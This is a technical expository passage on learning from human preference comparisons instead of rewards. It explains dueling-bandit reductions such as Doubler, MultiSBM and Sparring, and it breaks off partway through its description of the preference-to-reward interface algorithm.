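# Reducing preference-based reinforcement learning to reward-based reinforcement learning

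## What is given and what is asked when rewards are replaced by comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A learner takes a sequence of actions, the environment responds with new situations and with numbers called rewards, and the learner tries to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Preference-based reinforcement learning keeps this setup but replaces the rewards with comparisons. A person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, and the learner has only these choices to learn from.

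Comparisons replace rewards because good reward functions are hard to write down. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, note that a small change in the reward can produce very different learned behaviour, and that robotics engineers put much effort into rewards that still go wrong. Someone who could not score how well a robot carried a cup can often say which of two attempts was better. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, credit this kind of feedback with successes from robotics to large language models, where learning from it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

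### The problem with rewards

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, an episode length $H$ and transition probabilities $\mathbb{P}$. At step $h$ the learner is in state $s_h$ and picks an action $a_h$. The next state is random, and its distribution depends only on $s_h$ and $a_h$. The episode ends after $H$ steps, and the record $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ is called a trajectory. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The choice may depend only on the current state (a Markov policy) or on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

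Suppose each step pays a reward $r^*(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the total it collects on average,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)\Big],$$

and a policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable one.

Suppose a robot carries a cup from a counter to a table in two steps, so $H = 2$. It first picks a route, then a speed.

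| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Short route | 1 | Wet floor with probability 0.4, dry floor otherwise |
| Counter | Long route | 0.5 | Dry floor |
| Dry floor | Fast | 1 | End |
| Dry floor | Slow | 0.5 | End |
| Wet floor | Fast | 0 | End |
| Wet floor | Slow | 0.5 | End |

The best policy takes the short route, then goes fast on a dry floor and slowly on a wet one. Its value is $1 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.8$. Taking the short route and always going fast has value 1.6, so that policy is 0.2-optimal. Taking the long route has value 1.5 when going fast and 1.0 when going slowly. A learner starts without this table and has to run episodes to find out where each action leads and what reward it gives.

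### The comparison oracle

Now delete the reward column. The usual model assumes that the numbers still exist, as a hidden utility $r^*(\tau)$ that each trajectory is worth to the person, but the learner never sees them. It can only hand two trajectories to a comparison oracle, which is the model of the person. The oracle returns one bit,

$$o \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(r^*(\tau_1) - r^*(\tau_2))\big),$$

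where $o = 1$ means that the person prefers $\tau_1$. In other words the answer is a toss of a biased coin, and the difference in utility sets the bias. The function $\sigma$ that turns a difference into a probability is the link function. The most common choice is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\Pr[\tau_1 \succ \tau_2] = \frac{e^{r^*(\tau_1)}}{e^{r^*(\tau_1)} + e^{r^*(\tau_2)}}.$$

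Let $\tau_1$ be a fast trip over the short route with a dry floor (utility 2) and $\tau_2$ a fast trip over the long route (utility 1.5). The difference is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5) = 1/(1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.62$, so the person picks $\tau_1$ about 62 times in 100. If the alternative is instead a slow trip over the long route (utility 1), the difference is 1 and the person picks $\tau_1$ about 73 times in 100.

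The formula depends only on differences in utility. Adding 10 to every trajectory's utility leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so no number of comparisons can recover the absolute level. This does not affect the choice of policy, because adding a constant changes every policy's value by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

Wang and colleagues also restrict the learner to submitting trajectories that it has actually produced in the environment, since people may find it hard to judge artificial ones, such as random pixels. The model also rests on two assumptions about the person's choices. First, some utility must explain them, which rules out someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For such people, the aim has to become finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Second, the proofs require the link function to have a slope bound, meaning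 that its slope stays above some positive number $\alpha$ over all possible differences.

The oracle can compare either single state-action pairs or whole trajectories. It judges single pairs by their immediate reward, for example going fast on a wet floor against going slowly on it. These comparisons suit ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, which expect a reward at every step. A comparison of whole trajectories gives information only about their total rewards, not about which steps produced the difference. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason preference-based reinforcement learning is significantly harder than the dueling bandit, its one-state version, in which the learner only compares single actions.

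Whole-trajectory utilities can express more, though, because they need not be sums over steps. For example, someone might dislike a robot that takes a long route and then hurries, but not mind the route or the speed by itself. Pacchiano and colleagues allow utilities of this kind. The best policy may then have to depend on the history of the episode, since the current state no longer contains everything that affects the utility.

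### Two costs

A learner that works from comparisons uses both episodes in the environment and a person's time. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes it needs before its policy is good enough, normally $\varepsilon$-optimal with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Its query complexity is the number of comparisons it asks for along the way.

Xu and colleagues count exploration and human answers separately because human answers are often harder to obtain. A simulated robot can run through a million episodes overnight, but nobody will watch a million pairs of videos. The two counts also need not grow together. A learner might ask about every episode, or it might ask a few hundred questions early on and then run for a long time using what it has learned about the person's preferences. Xu and colleagues count single steps where others count episodes, which changes the figures by a factor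 of up to $H$.

Both counts look only at the final policy. If people have to live with the learner's behaviour while it learns, the better measure is regret, the value lost along the way. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, set out two versions of it. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy. Cardinal regret charges each round for the one policy $\pi_t$ that the learner runs:

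$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t)\big].$$

Dueling regret applies when the learner runs two policies in each round and shows the person both results. It charges for their average:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[V(\pi^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\pi_{1,t}) + V(\pi_{2,t})\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the robot's best policy (value 1.8) is compared with the slow trip over the long route (value 1.0) for 1,000 rounds. If the slow trip is only a fixed reference and not one of the learner's policies, the cardinal regret is zero. The dueling regret is $1.8 - 1.4 = 0.4$ per round, or 400 in total. If both robots instead take the long route at speed, each with value 1.5, both regrets are 0.3 per round. The second pairing is therefore worse than the first by the cardinal measure but better by the dueling one. It is also useless for learning, because the two trips are identical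 and the outcome of the comparison is a fair coin toss.

The right measure depends on who sees the second option. Kausik and colleagues argue that a company that shows its users two answers from a language model wants both to be good, but cardinal regret would allow one to be terrible.

One could also score policies by their probability of winning a comparison instead of by utility. Pacchiano and colleagues proved that for a logistic link and suitably bounded utilities, the two scores differ by at most a constant factor. However, their proof applies the link to the difference between the values of two policies, while a real person compares two particular trajectories, and this difference can matter. Xu and colleagues give the example of a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, compared with a policy that always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the value of the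 second, yet a person who always picks the trajectory with the higher utility would prefer the second policy's result nine times in ten. If the person's choices follow a logistic link instead, the first policy wins with probability about 0.52, because the rare large difference in utility changes the probability of winning much more than the frequent tiny one. The learner has to maximise utility, and the share of comparisons won is only evidence about it.

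### Reductions

A reduction solves a problem by translating it into one that already has a solution. Complexity theorists use reductions to rank problems by difficulty, and *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) dates their study in learning theory to the 1980s. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) defines a reduction from problem B to problem A as a map that turns any solution of A into a solution of B. If such a map exists, A is at least as hard as B, and any number of samples guaranteed to suffice for A also suffices for B.

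A learner that sees rewards can easily simulate comparisons. It computes the probability $\sigma(r^*(\tau_1) - r^*(\tau_2))$ that $\tau_1$ is preferred, samples an answer accordingly, and feeds it to any algorithm built for preferences. Learning from preferences is therefore at least as hard as learning from rewards. The reverse reduction is harder because a learner that has only comparisons must estimate rewards from the person's answers while the reward-based algorithm is running. These estimates will contain errors, so the algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards.

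A reduction can be black-box or white-box. A black-box reduction uses an existing algorithm unchanged and handles only its inputs and outputs. When the algorithm queries the reward of a trajectory, an intermediate layer returns an estimate, which the algorithm treats as a reward from the environment. The preference-to-reward interface (P2R) of Wang and colleagues is one such layer. A white-box reduction modifies the algorithm itself and reuses some of its parts. For example, many algorithms keep a confidence set, the set of all reward functions still compatible with the data. A white-box reduction can compute this set directly from the comparisons and leave the rest of the algorithm largely unchanged.

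The advantage of a black-box reduction is that one proof covers every reward-based algorithm that tolerates small errors, including algorithms not yet invented. Before 2023, according to Wang and colleagues, every result in the area came with its own specialised algorithm and analysis. The disadvantage is that the intermediate layer cannot use the algorithm's internal information, so it may ask the person more questions than necessary.

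### How much there is to learn about a utility

The number of questions the learner must ask depends on how complicated the person's utility might be. Proofs in this field usually measure that complexity with the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). Russo and Van Roy imagine an opponent, the eluder, who knows which functions the learner considers possible and keeps picking inputs whose values the learner cannot yet predict. The eluder dimension is the most inputs the opponent can pick this way.

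More exactly, let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of candidate functions and $\varepsilon > 0$ a tolerance. The input $x_i$ is $\varepsilon$-independent of its predecessors $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$ if two candidates $f, g \in \mathcal{F}$ exist with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j<i} \big(f(x_j) - g(x_j)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| > \varepsilon.$$

The two candidates nearly agree on all the inputs seen so far but disagree on the next one. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F}, \varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$, every input is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it.

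In the linear case the utility is $r^*(\tau) = \langle \phi(\tau), w \rangle$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known list of $d$ features and $w$ holds $d$ unknown weights. Two candidates that agree exactly on $d$ trajectories with linearly independent features agree on all trajectories, so there can be no further surprise. Allowing for the tolerance adds only a logarithmic factor, so the dimension is of order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, or roughly $d$. The robot's utility is linear, with one weight for each of the six rows of the table. A version with twenty steps and two actions at each step would have more than a million possible action sequences, but it would still have only six weights if the rewards came from the same six rows.

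*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows by a counting argument that the eluder dimension of a class without any structure is at most the number of inputs, and some utilities come close to this bound. Kausik and colleagues describe a combination lock with $H$ digits and $A$ options for each, where only the complete correct combination has any value and feedback comes only at the end. Each failed attempt rules out only one combination, and the eluder dimension is at least $A^H - 2$, which is 9,998 for four decimal digits. The lock is just as hard for learners with direct feedback on each attempt, so the difficulty comes from the utility and not the comparisons. Other classes lie between the two extremes. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) constructs a class with eluder dimension $d$ that would need exponentially many weights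 in $d$ to write as a linear function followed by an increasing link.

### The puzzle

A preference does not determine the rewards that produced it, and each answer gives only one noisy bit of information. Take the two fast trips again, with utilities 2 and 1.5. A learner that sees rewards needs to observe each trip only once to know which is better and by how much. With comparisons, it takes about 67 independent answers before an observed share of 62 percent is two standard errors above an even split. If the utilities differed by 0.05 instead of 0.5, it would take around 6,400 answers to reach the same margin.

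On this evidence, preferences should make learning much harder, as Xu and colleagues argued in 2020. They pointed out that efficient reward-based algorithms estimate how much reward will follow each action, which is impossible when rewards are hidden and can be recovered only up to a constant. The constant seems to be a less serious obstacle than the noise, since the learner can measure every trajectory against one fixed reference trajectory without changing the ranking of policies.

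But a learner with rewards has to deal with noise too. The floor is sometimes wet and sometimes dry, and it takes many episodes to find out how often. Xu and colleagues quote a lower bound for learning with visible rewards: in the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of $H|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ steps. With preferences, the bound on steps is the same, and there is a separate lower bound of order $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ on comparisons. Since these are only lower bounds, they don't show that a preference-based learner can get by with as few steps. They do leave open the possibility that it needs no extra episodes and can make up for the missing information with comparisons alone. The remaining question would then be how many comparisons it needs.

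## How were comparisons first turned into rewards for bandit algorithms?

The first reductions were for the dueling bandit, the one-state version of preference-based reinforcement learning. Its counterpart with visible rewards is the multi-armed bandit, in which each round the learner chooses an action, called an arm, and receives a random reward whose mean depends on the arm. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, showed how to play the dueling version with algorithms built for visible rewards.

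Ailon and colleagues' main example was web search. A search engine can interleave the results of two ranking functions on one page and treat the user's clicks as a vote for one of them. In round $t$ it shows a left arm $x_t$ and a right arm $y_t$, whose hidden utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have means $\mu(x_t)$ and $\mu(y_t)$. Dueling regret counts both arms, but users might benefit only from the option they choose. Ailon and colleagues show that regret counting only the chosen option is never larger on average than dueling regret, as long as the better option is more likely to be chosen, so their bounds cover it too.

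The reduction uses a bandit algorithm as a black box with three operations. "Reset" clears its memory, "advance" returns the next arm to pull, and "feedback" passes it a number between 0 and 1 as the reward for that arm. Any bandit algorithm that handles such rewards can be used, so the main problem is choosing what number to pass.

### One comparison as a reward

The answer rests on a linear link. If the two arms turn out to have utilities $u$ (left) and $v$ (right), the person prefers the right one with probability

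$$\Pr[b = 1 \mid u, v] = \frac{1 + v - u}{2}.$$

Suppose the left arm always comes from the same distribution, with mean utility $\mu'$. Because the formula is a straight line in $u$ and $v$, averaging over them just replaces each by its mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid y] = \frac{1 + \mu(y) - \mu'}{2}.$$

So $2b - 1$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mu(y) - \mu'$, and a single comparison is an unbiased reward up to a scale and a shift that is the same for every arm. The algorithm that picks the right-hand arm therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem with the same best arm and every gap between arms halved.

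Suppose three arms A, B and C have utilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and an opponent plays B or C with equal probability, so $\mu' = 0.4$. Then A wins 70 percent of its comparisons, B 60 percent and C 40 percent. The win rates of B and C are 0.1 and 0.3 below A's, half the true utility gaps of 0.2 and 0.6.

With a curved link the averaging step fails. Under the logistic link, arms with utilities 5 and 4 beat an opponent of utility 0 with probabilities 0.993 and 0.982, a gap of 0.011. Against an opponent of utility 4.5 the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the gap is 0.24. The same difference in utility looks about twenty times larger or smaller depending on the opponent. If an arm's utility is random, even the order can change. Let P always give 1, and let Q give 10 with probability 0.11 and otherwise 0, for a mean of 1.1. Against an opponent that always gives 0, P wins 73 percent of the time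 and Q only about 56 percent, so a bandit algorithm fed with wins would settle on the worse arm. (The preference-to-reward interface later got around the curvature by repeating a comparison and inverting the link.)

A changing opponent is a problem even when the link is linear, because $\mu'$ also changes. For example, B wins 70 percent of the time against C, while A wins only 50 percent against another copy of A. An algorithm that keeps a running average for each arm, as most bandit algorithms do, could then rank B above A.

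### Doubler

Doubler deals with the changing opponent by holding it fixed for long stretches. It divides time into epochs of $2, 4, 8, \dots$ rounds and keeps a list of arms for the left side, which at first holds a single arbitrary arm. In each epoch it does the following:

1. It resets the bandit algorithm.
2. In every round it draws the left arm uniformly from the list and takes the right arm from the bandit algorithm.
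3. It shows the pair and passes the algorithm 1 if the right arm wins and 0 if it loses.
4. At the end of the epoch it replaces the list with all the right arms just played, repetitions included.

Here are two epochs on arms A, B and C, starting with C on the list. The bandit algorithm is UCB, which tries each arm once and then plays the arm whose average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest. The outcomes are one possible draw.

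| Round | Left | Right | Chance that right wins | Reward passed on | Dueling regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | C | B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | A | B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | B | C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | A | A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After round 2 the list becomes {A, B}, with mean utility 0.7. Averaged over the left arm, A wins with probability 0.55, B with 0.45 and C with 0.25. Without the reset, UCB would compare B's win probability of 0.7 from the first epoch with A's 0.55 from the second. By round 6 each arm has had one trial, so UCB returns to A, the only one that won. The next list is {A, B, C, A}, whose mean utility of 0.6 is slightly lower than before. Short epochs consist mostly of exploration, and A dominates the list only once epochs get longer.

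The proof bounds the regret from each side separately. Let $B(n)$ be the bandit algorithm's maximum expected regret over $n$ rounds of its own problem. The gaps in that problem are half the true ones, and dueling regret also counts half of each arm's shortfall, so the right side adds at most $B(2^i)$ regret in epoch $i$. The left side repeats the mixture that the right side played in the previous epoch for twice as many rounds, so it adds at most $2B(2^{i-1})$. In the example, the right side adds 0.1 in the first epoch and the left side adds 0.2 in the second.

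The total regret over all epochs is at most three times $B(2) + B(4) + B(8) + \dots$, plus a constant for the first list and the regret of an unfinished last epoch. If $B(T)$ is of order $\log^p T$, each of the roughly $\log T$ epochs adds regret of at most that order, so the total grows as $\log^{p+1} T$. If $B(T)$ grows like a power of $T$, the last epochs contribute most of the regret, and the total is larger than $B(T)$ by only a constant factor. For $\sqrt{T}$, each term is about 0.71 times the next, so the sum is less than 3.5 times its last term.

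With UCB on finitely many arms, Doubler's regret is of order $\log^2 T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm. UCB with visible rewards has only one factor of $\log T$. The reduction is more attractive when there are infinitely many arms, which the earlier dueling methods that eliminate arms in a tournament cannot handle. If the arms are the points of a convex set and utility is linear in the point, the chance of winning is also linear up to a constant, so an algorithm for linear bandits still applies and keeps its regret of roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Doubler may have to store a whole epoch of plays, but in the linear case it can store just their average and play that point on the left.

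### MultiSBM and Sparring

For a finite set of $K$ arms, Ailon and colleagues removed the extra logarithm with a second reduction, MultiSBM. It runs $K$ copies of the bandit algorithm, one for each possible left arm. In each round, the previous right arm becomes the left arm, its copy picks the new right arm, and only that copy receives the result. For example, after the pair (C, A), A becomes the left arm and A's copy picks the right arm. Each copy's picks are therefore always compared with the same arm, even though the left arm can change between rounds.

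For large $T$, running $K$ copies of UCB gives total regret of order $\log T \sum_i 1/\Delta_i$, as for UCB itself, because the copies that belong to bad arms are seldom used. A bad arm appears on the left only after some copy has picked it on the right, which happens on the order of $\log T$ times, and a copy that runs for $\log T$ rounds has regret of order $\log\log T$. Almost all the regret therefore comes from the best arm's copy. Besides a bound on average regret, the proof requires that overplaying a bad arm be very unlikely, and UCB meets this condition with a slightly larger bonus.

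MultiSBM also tolerates some curvature. Ailon and colleagues state a version for fixed utilities in which the advantages of one arm over another need only add up along a chain to within a constant factor, and this constant affects only the lower-order terms. They left the proof to a longer version of the paper.

Sparring, the third reduction, is the simplest. One copy of the bandit algorithm picks the left arm and another picks the right. The copy whose arm wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Both copies keep changing which arms they pick, so the identity gives neither one a fixed reward distribution. Ailon and colleagues conjectured that Sparring's regret is nonetheless at most about the combined regret of its two copies. They had an argument for copies designed to handle adversarial rewards, which can change arbitrarily from round to round, but none for ordinary algorithms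 like UCB. They acknowledged that two copies of an ordinary algorithm might get each other stuck on bad arms.

The reverse reduction, from rewards to comparisons, is easy and limits how low the regret of these methods can go. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) gives an exact version for rewards of 0 or 1. It simulates a comparison between arms $x$ and $y$ by pulling each once, declaring the arm with the higher reward the winner and tossing a coin for ties. Arm $y$ then wins with probability exactly $(1 + \mu(y) - \mu(x))/2$. Simulating $T$ comparisons therefore takes $2T$ pulls and incurs twice the dueling regret, so any regret lower bound for bandits also holds, at half its value, for linear-link dueling bandits.

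### The experiments

Ailon and colleagues compared the three reductions with two specialised dueling algorithms, Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean. They used six arms and created 15 scenarios by combining five sets of utilities between 0.2 and 0.8 with three link functions (linear, logistic, and the ratio $\mu(x)/(\mu(x)+\mu(y))$). A sixteenth scenario took its preference probabilities from a real search engine. The plots average 400 runs of up to 32,000 rounds each. Sparring had the lowest regret in every scenario. MultiSBM and Interleaved Filter came next, with MultiSBM ahead in many of them.

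This is good evidence for Sparring on small problems, but the logistic runs are a weak test of the effect of curvature. The utilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so no difference exceeds 0.6. At a difference of 0.6, the logistic function gives 0.646, close to the 0.65 given by a straight line with the same slope at zero. The runs with the ratio link tested the effect of curvature better.

### The Sparring conjecture and preferences without a utility

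In *Tsallis-INF*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) proved a logarithmic regret bound for Sparring with the Tsallis-INF algorithm as its black box. Under a linear link, the opponent's choice raises or lowers every arm's chance of winning by the same amount, so the gaps between arms stay fixed. In such an environment, Tsallis-INF has regret of order $\sum_i \log T/\Delta_i$ if there is a single best arm. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ if the rewards are fully adversarial. Both bounds also hold for two copies of the algorithm playing against each other.

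The general conjecture still appears to be open. Zimmert and Seldin built an environment with fixed gaps and a moving baseline in which UCB and Thompson sampling (which plays each arm with its current probability of being the best) suffered almost linear regret. This gives reason to doubt that every good bandit algorithm can be used safely in Sparring, but they designed the baseline, and two copies of UCB playing each other may never produce a similar one. *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017) proves that a descendant of Sparring based on Thompson sampling chooses the best arm with probability tending to one when the link is approximately linear, which is a weaker result than the conjectured bound. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024), which uses Doubler and Sparring as baselines, still lists Sparring as having no regret guarantee. This is true of the general method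 but not of the Tsallis-INF version.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, then showed that this way of pairing two algorithms needs neither a linear link nor a utility. They start from a table $P_t(k, k')$ of the probabilities that arm $k$ beats arm $k'$ in round $t$, with no restriction on how the entries fit together. Since there are no utilities to lose, they measure regret against an arm $k$ in chances of winning. If the learner plays $k_t$ and $k'_t$, the round costs

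$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_t(k, k_t) + P_t(k, k'_t) - 1\big).$$

Each copy receives a loss of 1 when its arm loses and 0 when it wins, so the two copies' losses add up to 1 in every round. If each copy had instead played $k$ against the other's actual choice, their expected losses would have added up to $2 - P_t(k, k_t) - P_t(k, k'_t)$. Subtracting this sum from 1 gives twice the dueling regret for that round, so the expected dueling regret is the average of the two copies' regrets. The proof does not rely on averaging through a link function.

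The reduction needs a more capable black-box algorithm, because each copy's losses depend on an opponent that adapts. Saha and Gaillard used Tsallis-INF. For any sequence of tables, the regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT} + 1$. If the table is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time, the regret is also at most about $\sum_k 4\log T/\Delta_k$, where $\Delta_k$ is the winner's chance of beating $k$ minus one half. The same algorithm achieves both bounds without advance information about which case applies, a property known as best of both worlds. Earlier bounds for Condorcet winners had terms that grew with $K^2$ or with the inverse square of the smallest gap. If an adversary falsifies some of the answers, the bound grows by twice the total amount of corruption. In experiments with ten arms, the method generally had lower regret than four specialised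 algorithms, although one of them, double Thompson sampling, came close on some problems.

This also partly repairs the failure under curved links. Suppose each arm has a fixed utility and the link's slope is at least $\alpha$. An arm whose utility is $d$ below the best arm's loses to the best arm with probability at least $\frac{1}{2} + \alpha d$, so regret in utility is at most $1/\alpha$ times regret in win probability. The argument does not apply to arms with random utilities, like Q, and almost every policy in a multi-step problem has random utility.

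The idea has spread to other bandit problems. *One Arrow, Two Kills* (2022), for instance, pairs two algorithms in this way when some arms are unavailable in some rounds. Its regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case for earlier methods.

### A dueling bandit inside a multi-step problem

Xu and colleagues instead built a multi-step learner around an existing dueling-bandit algorithm, which they used as a black box. Their first method, Preference-based Policy Search, works backwards from the last step and assumes a simulator that can start in any state. At each state it runs a dueling bandit whose arms are the available actions. To compare two actions, it tries each one, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and shows the person the two resulting partial trajectories.

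With the cup-carrying robot, it first compares fast with slow on the dry floor, and again on the wet floor. Then it compares the two routes from the counter, each followed by the better speed. The short route now has value 1.8 and the long one 1.5. Under a logistic link, the short route wins with probability 0.62 when the floor is dry and 0.5 when it is wet, which gives about 0.57 overall.

In place of a link for single trajectories, Xu and colleagues assume something about policies. Whenever policy $\pi_1$ has a higher value than $\pi_2$ from some state, a random trajectory of $\pi_1$ must beat a random trajectory of $\pi_2$ with probability at least

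$$\tfrac{1}{2} + C_0\big(V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_2)\big)$$

for some constant $C_0 > 0$, where both values count from that state. In the robot's choice of route, a value difference of 0.3 produces a margin of 0.073, which allows $C_0$ to be up to about 0.24. The assumption always holds if the chance of preferring a trajectory is linear in the difference in reward. It also holds if the transitions are deterministic and the better trajectory always wins with the same probability above one half.

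A logistic link for single trajectories does not guarantee this condition. If P and Q from above are treated as policies, Q has the higher value but beats P only about 35 percent of the time. The condition can fail even without noise in the answers. Xu and colleagues prove that when a person always picks the trajectory with more reward, three policies can still form a cycle in which each beats the next.

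Under the assumption, an error of about $\varepsilon/H$ at each state adds up to at most $\varepsilon$ over an episode. With a suitable dueling algorithm, the method needs on the order of $H^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. This is $H^2$ times the lower bound. The dueling algorithm also requires the preferences to be consistent with a ranking.

Without a simulator, the learner has to find its own way to each state. The second method, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search, sets a reward of 1 for reaching a given state and uses an ordinary reward-based algorithm to learn to get there. The learner then runs the dueling bandit as before. One version keeps the same number of comparisons. Another uses about $|\mathcal{S}|/H$ times as many and reduces the leading term in the number of steps by a factor of $H/\varepsilon$. Both also take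 on the order of $H^3|\mathcal{S}|^4|\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon$ steps to learn to reach states, so the reduction is noticeable only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/|\mathcal{S}|$.

The reward-based algorithm here receives only the invented reward. The person's answers go to a separate dueling bandit for each state, and the method never estimates what a trajectory is worth. This works when the states can be listed and visited one by one. Xu and colleagues left larger problems to future work.

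## How does the preference-to-reward interface work?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a trajectory's reward, which none of the methods so far estimates. The preference-to-reward interface (P2R) of Wang and colleagues estimates it, and requests new comparisons only when the answers to earlier ones leave the reward too uncertain.

### Two simpler ways to get rewards

The most direct method is to have the person compare the new trajectory with a fixed one after each episode, repeating the comparison enough times to estimate how often the new one wins. Applying the inverse of the link function to this frequency gives the difference in utility between the two trajectories. The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with visible rewards, but Wang and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and that training has to stop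 after each episode to wait for the person.

The first drawback alone rules the method out for large problems. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) cites a 2021 system that learned complex tasks using 100 to 1,000 human answers while taking about a million steps in its environment. Asking about every step would have required at least a thousand times as many answers.

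The other simple method is to learn a complete reward function first and then run an ordinary algorithm on it. Wang and colleagues give the training of InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human preferences, as an example. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version with a proof, for utilities that are linear in known features. Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows:

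1. It explores the environment without any reward and estimates the transition probabilities.
2. It picks pairs of policies whose expected features differ in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and runs each pair once.
3. People compare all the resulting pairs of trajectories.
4. It fits the utility to the answers by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for the fitted utility.

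Many people can answer in parallel because the third step does not depend on later steps. The same trajectories can be used to learn many reward functions. The number of comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward, not the complexity of the transitions.

The first step, exploring without rewards, takes the most episodes. A learner that sees rewards can neglect regions where they are low, but without them it has to explore every state that some policy could reach with appreciable probability, because any of these might turn out to be valuable. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) proves that in the worst case a learner needs on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes before it can plan for any reward it is given afterwards, compared with about $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|H^2/\varepsilon^2$ when the reward is known from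 the start. In an environment with 1,000 states, exploring first can therefore take about 1,000 times as many episodes.

This comparison may be too harsh on the reward-first method. Jin and colleagues' lower bound applies to a learner that must plan from stored data alone, while a learner that has fitted a reward could return to the environment and run an ordinary algorithm. It would then mainly need to have found a way to reach every relevant state. In the upper bound for Jin and colleagues' own method, this part takes on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|^4|\mathcal{A}|H^7/\varepsilon$ episodes, which grows more slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A learner with visible rewards would still not have to do this exploration.

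P2R avoids the extra exploration by leaving exploration to the reward-based algorithm. It learns the reward only for trajectories that the algorithm produces, and only as accurately as the algorithm needs.

### The algorithm

P2R starts with a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, such as all linear functions of certain features, and assumes that the true utility $r^*$ is one of them. It must also know the link function $\sigma$. Since comparisons reveal only differences in utility, P2R measures every trajectory against a single reference trajectory $\tau_0$. Write

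$$\tilde r(\tau) = r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$$

for the relative reward of $\tau$ according to a candidate $r$.

Before training begins, P2R does two things:

1. It sets up a confidence set $\mathcal{B}$, which at first contains every candidate in $\mathcal{R}$, and two empty records. The record $\mathcal{D}$ will hold the trajectories that the person has judged, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{hist}}$ will hold every label that P2R has ever returned.
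2. It runs a random policy for one episode and keeps the result as $\tau_0$.

Whenever the reward-based algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, P2R goes through these steps:

3. If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{hist}}$ already contains a label for $\tau$, P2R returns that label.
4. Otherwise it finds the two candidates in $\mathcal{B}$ whose relative rewards for $\tau$ lie furthest apart. If they differ by less than $2\varepsilon_0$, P2R takes the relative reward from any candidate in $\mathcal{B}$, stores it in $\mathcal{D}_{\text{hist}}$ and returns it. The person does nothing.
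5. If they differ by $2\varepsilon_0$ or more, the comparison oracle compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. Let $\bar o$ be the share of comparisons that $\tau$ wins.
6. P2R inverts the link by choosing the difference in utility that best matches this share: $\hat r = \arg\min_{x \in [-H, H]} |\sigma(x) - \bar o|$.
7. It stores $\hat r$ in both records and removes from $\mathcal{B}$ every candidate that fits the person's answers badly, meaning every $r$ with
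$$\sum_{(\hat r, \tau) \in \mathcal{D}} \big(\tilde r(\tau) - \hat r\big)^2 > \beta.$$
8. It returns $\hat r$.

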